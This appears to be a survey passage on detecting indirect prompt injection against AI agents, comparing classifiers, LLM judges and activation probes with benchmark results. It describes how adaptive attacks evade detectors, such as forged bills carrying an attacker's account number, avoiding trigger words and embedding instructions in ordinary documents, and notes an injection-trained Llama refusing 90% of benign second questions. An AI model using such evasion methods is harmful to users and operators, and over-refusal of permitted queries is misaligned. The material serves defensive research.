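Another detector flags embeddings whose length as vectors is unusual. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested this detector and a perplexity filter against an attacker who planted ten passages. Versions of the attack adapted to the perplexity filter kept most of their success. The version adapted to the length check succeeded only 9.6% of the time, although its designers expected further work could improve it.

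*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that uses embeddings to examine each sentence in context. It embeds the user's request together with the whole document, removes one sentence, and embeds the rest again. The difference between the two embeddings reflects what that sentence adds, given the user's request. The same sentence can therefore score differently when the request changes.

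Liu and colleagues tested the detector against an attacker who could query the defended agent and reword the injection, but could not see the detector. The detector outperformed existing defences on attack success, utility or both. It is trained on labelled malicious sentences, including paraphrased ones, so it is a classifier rather than a pure anomaly detector.

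## Trained prompt-injection classifiers

Perplexity filters miss injections written in fluent prose. A classifier should do better because it learns from labelled examples of injections. Companies and academic groups have released several such classifiers, and one stops every attack in some tests with a fixed set of attacks. The classifiers do much worse when attackers rewrite their injections, largely because they have learned the typical wording of known attacks.

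### How developers train and place them

According to Nasr and colleagues, Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and the academic PIGuard were all made by fine-tuning a model from the BERT family, which analyses text rather than writing it, on a mixture of benign prompts and known jailbreaks or injections. The second version of Prompt Guard is available with 86 million or 22 million parameters, both tiny compared with the model that runs an agent.

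Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a classifier of this type from the same base model that Protect AI used. The software cuts each prompt to 256 tokens, and the model condenses it into a list of numbers. A final layer turns that list into two scores, one for benign and one for malicious, and the classifier picks the label with the higher score. During training, the software compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts every layer of the model to reduce the error. Akhi trained the classifier on 4,212 prompts, going through the full set twice.

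A trained prompt-injection classifier may treat a word like "ignore" as proof of an attack. PIGuard's developers tried to prevent this by adding benign prompts that contain such words to the training data.

DataFilter, by contrast, is a fine-tuned language model that reads the user's request together with a tool output, then returns the output with any injected instructions removed. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders can test its verdicts but can't inspect its design or training data.

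A safeguard usually runs the classifier on each tool output before the agent reads it. It can block a flagged output or remove only part of it. Scoring sentences separately prevents an attacker from diluting an injection with benign text, but the classifier then lacks the context that might show whether a sentence belongs in the output.

### When the attacker can see the detector's score

Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor on 80 cases from AgentDojo, which simulates tasks in workplace, messaging and travel applications. Their attack program used a language model to rewrite each injection, with up to 800 queries per case. It had access to the agent's responses, the detector's confidence scores and any alarms the detector raised.

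The table shows results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for the last column, which shows the adaptive result for GPT-5 Mini. The median number of queries covers only the cases where the attack succeeded.

| Detector | Utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Median queries | Adaptive ASR on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
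| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The adaptive attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, but with that detector the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks as it did without one. Prompt Guard preserved the agent's utility but hardly lowered the success rate of even the fixed attack.

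The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector, so testing a detector with only that model and attack would have given an ASR of zero even if the detector did nothing. Nasr and colleagues left out some attack goals for Protect AI because it had mistaken the secret the attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it. The 81% for Protect AI therefore does not show that the detector helped the attacker.

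Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections by hand and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know whether a defence was present. They produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors, including 123 in the strictest setting. People and the attack program both attempted 29 scenarios, some of which used other kinds of defence. At least one person succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

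Most individual submissions failed. They succeeded 23.8% of the time against a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with Prompt Guard, and 9.3% of the time against the same agent without it. These rates are a poor measure of the detector's protection, because participants earned more points for shorter injections and so had a reason to resubmit variations of attacks that already worked.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine notes about company procedures and did not openly contradict the user. A detector that sees only the note can't tell whether the procedure is real. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors could not flag such text without also raising many more false alarms.

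### When the attacker sees only successes

Few attackers can read a detector's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with a less informed attacker, who can plant instructions in a document and count how often the agent follows them. The attacker does not know which defence is running or what the user requested, and cannot see the agent's reasoning. The same injection must also work for several user requests that lead the agent to that document.

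AutoDojo starts with injections from earlier attacks. In each of six rounds, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviews how often each injection worked and writes a new one. AutoDojo then returns the new injection that succeeded most often. Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo on 389 combinations of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel applications. The classifiers scored each sentence of a tool output, and the safeguard deleted any sentence they flagged.

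| Filter on a GPT-4o-mini agent | Utility with no attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but more than a quarter of the rewritten attacks did. AutoDojo did slightly worse than the fixed attack where there was little or no protection, because Ma and colleagues did not let it reuse any of the original injections. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better.

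Running this method for more than six rounds added little. Against PIGuard, the ASR was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. Giving the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason each injection had failed lowered the ASR from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker, a language model, began to write text that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent. Evading a detector can therefore make an injection less effective, as expected from the argument about conserved features. However, the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues had similar information and many more queries, and they reached much higher success rates.

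The filters also deleted material that the agent needed. PIGuard and Protect AI reduced utility by between a quarter and a half on every model in the main tests. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with longer tasks, Protect AI reduced the GPT-4o-mini agent's utility from 46.7% to 1.7%. DataFilter reduced utility only slightly on AgentDojo, but it was the least effective of the three filters that stopped most fixed attacks.

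Attacks succeeded much less often against some newer models:

| Agent's model | Utility without filter / with PIGuard | AutoDojo ASR without filter / with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 / 43.9% | 52.4 / 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 / 45.6% | 16.5 / 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 / 47.4% | 8.7 / 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 / 47.4% | 1.8 / 0.8% |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard prevented about one successful attack per hundred attempts but also stopped the agent from completing about 23 in every hundred legitimate tasks. The model itself provided nearly all the protection. The low attack success rates apply to an attacker with six rounds and little feedback. They come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

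### When the content decides what to do

When a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the agent has to get the amount and recipient from that file, so a forged bill can redirect the payment without giving the agent any new command. In one test that Ma and colleagues describe, PIGuard deleted almost all of an injection that openly addressed the AI assistant. AutoDojo's version resembled an ordinary bill with the attacker's account number. PIGuard left every sentence in place, and the agent paid the attacker.

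Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much the agent had to take from the content it read. Some requests specified the action and all its details, such as a request to change an address to a stated one. Others specified the action but left the agent to find details in the content, as in the bill example. The most open requests, such as one to do everything on an online to-do list, left the agent to find even the action there. The table gives AutoDojo's attack success rate (ASR) against the GPT-4o-mini agent.

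| Filter | Action and details specified | Only action specified | Content decides the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |

Open requests were riskier even without a filter, and the filters also helped less with them. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 46% for fully specified requests but by only 32% for the most open ones. With an open request, the agent is supposed to follow instructions in the content, so an instruction there is weak evidence of an attack.

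The figures for the most open requests come from only 24 cases across four user tasks. AgentDyn has 12 such tasks, and the pattern appeared again in its software-development and shopping applications but not in its everyday-assistant application. Ma and colleagues found that the agent in that application followed similar steps, and so encountered similar injections, whatever the user asked. Defences that restricted the agent's actions showed no comparable weakness on open requests in AgentDojo.

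### Trigger words and position

Two trained classifiers flagged benign prompts more often when the prompts contained words common in attacks, which suggests that they react to those words rather than recognise malicious intent. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 113 such prompts. Protect AI's classifier flagged 53.9% of these, compared with 13.8% of ordinary benign prompts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5%, compared with 7.4%.

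Those two sets of prompts may have differed in other ways, so Li and colleagues also removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts. Protect AI's false-alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% and Prompt Guard's from 11.5% to 1.7%, so the words had caused many of the false alarms. These tests contained no attacks, but they suggest that an attacker could lower a classifier's score by avoiding the same words.

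Li and colleagues also found that training can teach a model to distrust text because of its position. They gave language models two harmless questions in a row. In one set of general-knowledge tests, a version of Llama 3 trained to resist injections refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused less than 1% of the first and 4% of the second. Attacks in the training data often came at the end of a prompt, so the model learned to reject whatever came last. They measured this effect in models trained to resist injections, not in separate classifiers such as Protect AI's.

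### Harmless wording inside an ordinary document

An instruction to answer in another language contains no harmful words, but it is an injection when a stranger plants it in a document. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how three classifiers score such instructions, alone and inside ordinary documents. A score of 0 means full confidence that the text is benign, and 1 means full confidence that it is an attack.

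| Classifier | Instruction alone | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.049 | 0.003 |

A detector should score an instruction higher when it is placed in a document, because that makes it an indirect injection. Protect AI's score instead fell to about a seventh of its original value. The larger Prompt Guard model scored the instruction near zero in both settings.

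To test whether the extra length caused the drop in Protect AI's score, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either a normal document or neutral padding. The score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so the normal text hid the instructions, much as added benign code hides malware from a detector that weighs benign evidence.

Biswas then tested 150 injections that changed the form of the agent's output, for instance by making it translate or encode its reply. Each classifier's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of benign standalone prompts. Protect AI and the larger Prompt Guard each missed 69% of the injections, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 97%. Protect AI also flagged 40% of benign documents, so flagging 40% of all documents at random would have caught more of the attacks than the 31% it caught.

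The paper's main claim is that classifiers are almost certain when they miss an attack, but their thresholds nearly guarantee this result. Biswas measures certainty as 1 minus the score, averaged over all missed attacks, and every average was at least 0.99. Protect AI's threshold was 0.028, so any attack it missed scored below 0.028, which counts as more than 97% certainty.

Other results in the paper do not depend on the threshold. The larger Prompt Guard gave the 150 injections an average score of about 0.003, so an operator who read the score as a probability would think an attack was extremely unlikely. Its AUROC for separating these injections from benign documents was 0.63, and Protect AI's was 0.42, which is worse than chance.

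Calibration error, a standard check that measures how far a classifier's scores are from the true frequency of attacks, can miss this problem. On a set of 60 injected scams and false claims among 778 benign documents, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error was low because most of the documents were benign and the classifier scored most of those correctly.

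Biswas also checked whether the missed injections worked. Two small open models, defended only by the classifier, followed 41% and 43% of all the injections when asked to summarise the documents. For Protect AI and the larger Prompt Guard, the missed injections worked about as often as the ones they caught. These two classifiers missed 53% to 68% of the injections that worked.

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, tested detectors on both text and images. Some detectors caught explicit written instructions and visible changes to images with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed when the attack contained no explicit instruction or changed an image imperceptibly.

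### Would more training data help?

Developers can add newly discovered attacks to the training data, but a classifier can be much less accurate when types of attack are missing from it. In Akhi's experiments, a classifier tested on a random tenth of its own data scored 100%, though 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that labelling every prompt malicious would have scored.

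More of the same training data or a larger model did not consistently help. Adding 24 examples of two withheld types, encoded instructions and instructions split into pieces, raised accuracy on a test of those types from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the classifier then treated the format itself as evidence of an attack. In a separate test, the share of harmless encoded prompts it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

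A classifier trained on broad data can still miss attacks from another source. The second version of Protect AI's classifier was 93.6% accurate on Akhi's synthetic prompts but caught only 37% of 60 injections written by people. A classifier from the company deepset caught 98% of those 60, but it had been trained on other examples from the same collection.

Ma and colleagues agree that training on AutoDojo's injections could make a classifier harder to evade. But an attacker can run AutoDojo again on the retrained classifier, so the developer would need to show that the new search fails. As with malware detectors, catching the disguises used in training is weak evidence that a classifier will catch new ones.

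### Using a language model as the judge

A larger model may detect attacks that a small classifier misses. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, whether each document contained an injection. Its AUROC on the 150 output-changing injections was 0.91, far higher than the small classifiers' scores. It still missed 80.5% of them because the threshold, which was set on standalone prompts, was too strict for documents. It flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with a modest increase in false alarms.

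Attackers can also target a judge that follows instructions. When Biswas added an instruction for the judge to approve the document, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same instruction made the small classifiers much more likely to flag the document, and the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate fell from 56% to 4%. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is running therefore takes a risk by addressing it directly.

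### Reading the user's request

Whether an instruction is an attack depends on what the user asked for, so a detector should benefit from reading the user's request too. But access to the request is not enough by itself: DataFilter has it, and AutoDojo still nearly tripled the attack success rate against it on GPT-4o-mini.

The detector from Liu and colleagues did better. It measures how much each sentence changes the meaning of the request and document together. They compared it with other filters on a GPT-4o-mini agent, using AutoDojo for the adaptive attacks. Their averages weight each application equally, so the figures differ slightly from those of Ma and colleagues.

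| Filter | AgentDojo: utility / adaptive ASR | AgentDyn: utility / adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 / 52.5% | 46.7 / 35.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.2 / 33.8% | 40.0 / 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5 / 26.7% | 20.0 / 17.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 57.6 / 8.0% | 36.7 / 8.6% |

The detector stopped more adaptive attacks than PIGuard and deleted less of the useful material. A language model created its training data from examples in AgentDojo, which may have improved its results on that benchmark. AgentDyn is a better test because its tools, tasks and attack goals were new to the detector. Two of the detector's three developers, Ma and Vorobeychik, also worked on AutoDojo, so a test with another group's adaptive attack would be stronger evidence.

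Context mattered most on AgentDyn's longer tasks. Without the user's request, the agent's utility fell from 36.7% to 28.3%, and without the surrounding sentences it fell to 16.7%. The adaptive ASR also fell slightly in both cases, but only because the detector deleted so much text that the agent could do less overall. On AgentDojo, removing either kind of context made little difference.

Liu and colleagues then trained the detector on paraphrased injections. When these made up 1% of the training weight, the adaptive ASR on AgentDojo fell from 8.0% to 3.8% and utility fell from 57.6% to 50.5%. At 5%, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but utility was 41.7% there and only 3.3% on AgentDyn. The best balance between security and utility also varied by application. Extra training greatly reduced successful attacks on the banking agent with almost no loss of utility, but on software-development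 tasks it gave little protection and reduced utility much more.

The detector can only keep or delete whole sentences. If an attacker puts an instruction in a sentence that the agent also needs, deleting it stops the attack but may prevent the agent from finishing the task. Context is also sometimes not enough to identify an attack. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a company it has never dealt with before, the request and the document may not show whether the account number is genuine.

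### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that some attacks will escape any filter with much less computing power than the model it protects. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that reading it takes a certain amount of computation. If the model can do that much computation but the filter cannot, the model can read a harmful instruction that the filter can't distinguish from harmless text.

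The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. It differs from the limit set by total variation distance, which applies when attacks and benign text overlap. Here they may be completely different, but telling them apart takes more computation than the filter has. A small classifier could therefore fail where a detector with unlimited computing power would succeed.

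The theorem shows that such models and attacks can exist, but not that any current agent would solve a puzzle hidden in an email. It also does not estimate how often a filter would miss ordinary injections, and it concerns harmful prompts in general rather than indirect injection. The attacks in AutoDojo worked with plain business language and needed no cryptography. For current products, the theorem is mainly a reason not to expect a small filter to catch everything, however good its training data.

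### Classifiers as a cheap screen

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard, for example, reduced the fixed attack's success on GPT-4o-mini from 58.6% to zero, so it could stop attackers who copy published injections without testing them. It helps much less when the model already ignores those injections.

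The added running time is often modest. In the AgentDojo tests by Liu and colleagues, agents took about 1.2 times as long with Prompt Guard as with no defence, 1.6 times with Protect AI and 1.7 times with PIGuard. With DataFilter, which runs a full language model, they took 2.3 times as long. The detector from Liu and colleagues added almost no time.

A screen may also force attackers to make more attempts. PIGuard raised the median number of queries for a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. The extra queries help the defender if the operator investigates alarms and blocks whoever sent the text, but they help much less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent and send only the version that works.

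An operator needs to set the threshold using the kind of material the agent will read. In Biswas's tests, thresholds that flagged 1% of benign standalone prompts also flagged 2.7% of benign documents for the smaller Prompt Guard, 14.5% for the larger one and 39.7% for Protect AI. Even at 2.7%, an agent that reads 50 documents per task would have at least one flagged in about 75% of tasks, assuming independent errors. Sending flagged text to a slower check, or asking the user before a risky action, would avoid much of the utility loss that Ma and colleagues measured when the safeguard deleted flagged text.

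## Probes on the agent's internal states

A text classifier scores the words of a tool output, while a probe scores a language model's internal state as it reads them. Because the model has combined the tool output with the rest of the conversation, that state may hold information that the words alone do not. Probes also add little computation, since the agent's model computes the state anyway. In tests with fixed attacks, simple probes separate injected from clean material almost perfectly, but part of that success comes from cues unrelated to the injection.

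### What a probe reads

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation, and the next layer updates that list using the tokens that came before. Many probes read only the last token's hidden state, because the model uses it to choose what to write next. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested a version of the open model Qwen with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

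Most probes are linear. They multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

z = w · h + b

The probe computes z = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It turns z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the probe raises an alarm. Developers find the weights from labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged.

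Only someone who can run the model can read its hidden states, which rules out outside users of closed models. A company may be able to get around this by running a small open model alongside a closed agent and probing the small model instead, which takes some extra computation. Dong and colleagues fed conversations from other models' agents into Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its probe detected injections about as well as those models' own probes did.

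### Four designs

*Get my drift?* (2024) introduced TaskTracker, which records the model's internal state after it reads the user's task and again after it also reads the external text. A classifier examines the difference. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the state should still mostly reflect summarising when the email only supplies facts, but should shift when the email contains a task of its own. A later contest on attacking an email assistant included TaskTracker among its defences.

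In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a model only the external text, without the user's task, and apply a linear classifier to the last token's state at one layer. They trained the classifier on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 with an inserted instruction. PIShield therefore detects whether the text contains an instruction, regardless of any conflict with the user's request.

Attention Tracker uses a different part of the computation. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. Many separate components, called attention heads, each set their own weights. According to *Attention Tracker* (2024), an injection draws weight away from the user's instruction in certain heads, which the paper calls the distraction effect. The detector computes a focus score for each of those heads:

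focus = A(task) / (A(task) + A(external text))

One detector measures each attention head's focus, which is the task's share of the total weight that the last token gives to the task and the external text. If a head puts 0.3 on the task and 0.1 on the external text, its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses those weights, the focus falls to 0.25. The detector averages the scores across the chosen heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. Its designers call the method training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that someone must still choose the heads by comparing normal and attacked examples.

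An exposure probe predicts whether the agent has just read an injection. Dong and colleagues labelled each point where an agent was about to act as positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it. Their linear probe uses the agent's internal state at the last token before the reply.

Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with the two older designs, on clean texts and on several collections of attacks:

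| Detector | Clean short texts flagged | Clean long documents flagged | Attacks missed, average | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0–5% | 71% and 86% | 31.7% | 0.52 s |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98% and 99% | 55.3% | 0.04 s |
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0% and 2% | 1.4% | 0.03 s |

The two percentages for long documents come from separate collections. PIShield had an advantage there because its training data included passages of up to 10,000 words. The clean texts were also mostly reference passages, stories and exam questions, which contain few instructions. Office email contains many legitimate instructions, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions in the data.

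### A high score without the model

Dong and colleagues trained exposure probes on AgentDojo runs by eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and tested them on applications, attack styles and developer instructions that were absent from training. The AUROC at the best layer was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic because the layer was chosen by its test result. The comparison used in the test is a larger problem.

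Kale and Vishwanath followed the same procedure with six open models and about 23,000 runs per model. They also fitted a simple classifier to seven conversation statistics that don't use the model's internal states. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the number of messages so far, and three measure text length. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen during training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

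The statistics work so well because the standard test takes its negative examples, the moments when the agent has not just read an injection, from other points in the same attacked runs. AgentDojo places injections at predictable steps, and an injection usually makes the tool output longer, so timing and length largely reveal whether the agent has just read one.

Dong and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing results on training and held-out data, and the gap shrank as they added training examples. That check finds cues that exist only in the training data. Position in the conversation is an equally good cue in both sets, so relying on it creates no gap.

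Shortcuts may also explain a disagreement about where the signal comes from. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in a model without instruction training, and concluded that PIShield depends on a model's ability to recognise instructions. But exposure probes reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 on two such models. Any model's states can reflect position and length, so a probe might score well on such a model without detecting instructions.

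### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath built fairer comparisons by holding the moment fixed. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attack plants a formatted block in that file, addressed to the agent, which asks for a payment to the attacker. The researchers made four variations:

- The *clean twin* is the same moment in a run without the injection.
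- The *harmless look-alike* keeps the formatted block but replaces the request with a notice, such as news that a meeting has moved.
- The *harmless instruction* is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop.
- The *plain-text attack* keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting.

A good probe should flag only the original and plain-text attacks. Standard probes also flagged most of the harmless cases. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data. They call the added harmless examples "matched negatives" because they share the attack's position or formatting but not its request. They also replaced the standard training recipe with one that uses stronger regularisation, which discourages large weights.

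The table gives medians over the six models. All rows except the first and last use the default threshold of 0.5.

| | Standard probe, seen applications | Matched negatives, seen applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against its clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
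| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Successful attacks flagged, stricter threshold | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The standard probe detected something about the injection itself, since it scored an AUROC of 0.87 against clean twins, while conversation statistics scored only 0.65 to 0.75. But the probe also responded to timing and formatting, which pushed the scores of harmless cases above the threshold.

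Each kind of negative training example removed one shortcut. With the new training recipe and the standard data, the probe flagged 57% of twins and 96% of look-alikes in seen applications. Adding twins to the training data cut these rates to 22% and 89%. Adding look-alikes instead cut them to 37% and 12%, and adding both cut them to 16% and 9%.

What the probe learned about formatting carried over only partly to other styles of attack. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two formats that appeared only in attacks in the probe's training data. The probe still flagged 49% of these notices in applications included in training. Developers would need to train on harmless look-alikes in every format they expect, and an attacker can invent new formats.

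The last row of the table uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. At this threshold, the standard probe sends about as many items to a second check as the improved probe. The improved probe catches 95% of successful attacks, up from 79%. Most of that gain came from the new training recipe, which reached 91% on the standard data. The matched negatives mainly reduced false alarms on look-alikes, from 22% with the standard probe to 2%. An operator whose traffic contains little instruction-like text would therefore gain less from the matched negatives than the results at the default threshold suggest.

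### Weaker detection in new applications

When Kale and Vishwanath tested the improved probe on applications it was not trained on, false alarms stayed low but detection became unreliable. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of clean twins. The improved probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B and 82% on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 78% and 30% for the standard probe. Both probes caught 91% on gpt-oss-20b. On two Nemotron models the improved probe caught 54% and 58%, slightly less than the standard probe, and on Qwen3.5-9B it caught only 31%.

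The choice of threshold also mattered. When the operator set it using normal traffic from the new application, the standard probe flagged a median of 87% of successful attacks and the improved probe flagged 74%. For four of the six models, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the improved probe missed.

A filter that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output, trained on the same matched data, separated attacks from clean twins about as well as the probe did or better. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on local traffic. With the threshold from the training applications, it caught only 38%, while the probe caught 82%. The filter was also weaker on attacks without the formatting. So the probe's scores transferred better, but a detector can recognise AgentDojo's formatted attacks without using a model's internal states. AgentDojo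 also reuses the attacker's account details within each application, which may have helped all the detectors in the applications they were trained on.

Probes that detect harmful user requests, a related problem, have failed far more badly on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the datasets they were trained on. On two other collections of harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 43%, and in many cases less than 10%.

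Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something harmless, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the altered requests. When the researchers rephrased these requests, the probes correctly accepted 83 to 100% of them in the combinations tested. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets, much as text classifiers learn trigger words. A simple word-count model did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. These experiments did not involve planted text or agents, so the rates do not transfer to injection probes, but Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes reveal the same kind of error.

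### Recognising an injection and obeying it

An exposure probe is trained to detect whether an injection is present, but the operator mostly cares about injections that succeed. Gupta and Tembey tested how well five methods detect the presence of an injection and how well they detect its success, using 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and 1,000 benign prompts in the same format. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 times on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

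Two of the five methods came from research on how models work. The role probe measures how closely the model's internal representation of planted text resembles that of the developer's instructions. J-Lens translates hidden states into words the model may be about to use, and Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on whether those words relate to attacks. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the benign prompts.

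| Method | Qwen, failed attacks | Qwen, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| J-Lens | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Exposure probe | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.615 | 0.855 |
| Role probe | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall AUROC (0.793 and 0.794), but PIShield does best on attacks that do no harm, while Attention Tracker does best on attacks that work.

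Gupta and Tembey explain the difference by distinguishing whether the model recognises an injection as an attack from whether the injection influences its response. An injection that explicitly tells the model to drop its instructions is easy to recognise, and therefore easy to refuse. The model may barely recognise a subtler one and still be influenced by it. But to obey the injection, the model has to draw on the planted text, and Attention Tracker measures how much it does so. If this explanation is right, an attack that resembles normal content is more likely to escape a detector that looks for suspicious instructions than one that measures influence.

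Recognition also does not guarantee a safe response. Dong and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, analyzed 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the exposure probe flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not mention the risk.

Dong and colleagues used the probe to close this gap. When it raises an alarm, their software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections and repeats the warning for the next three turns. On eight difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. Giving the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks but lowered task completion to 54.3%. The probe mattered less for a stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B,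 where a plain reminder after every tool output cut attack success from 34.6% to 0.1% and the model completed almost the same share of legitimate tasks as with the probe-based method.

Some independent evidence supports the split between recognition and influence. Gupta and Tembey report that the developers of another detector, BASIS, trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether they would succeed. The first probe separated injected from clean prompts perfectly, but its AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second.

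Gupta and Tembey's evidence is weaker than the table's consistent pattern may make it seem. Successful and failed attacks probably also differed in wording, length and type, and the researchers did not match them on these features. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks came from a single method of strengthening failed attacks. Most examples asked the model to summarise or analyse one document, with no tools and no earlier steps.

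Gupta and Tembey also had to adapt the methods. PIShield normally reads only the external text, but here it received the whole prompt, including the user's task, which is itself an instruction. They trained it on 680 pairs of prompts, a small fraction of the original training data. The exposure probe was built from AgentDojo conversations but had to score single prompts. PIShield's score of 0.637 for successful attacks on Qwen therefore does not contradict the 1.4% miss rate its developers measured with a different model, input and set of attacks.

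### Attention in long tool outputs

Attention Tracker's score of 0.949 depends on prompt format. Kawasaki and Lee tested the method on AgentDojo, where injections sit inside long, structured tool outputs. Its average AUROC over five older models was 0.57, close to chance, when the attention heads were chosen on synthetic examples, as the method's designers recommend. On short injection prompts, the average was 0.97.

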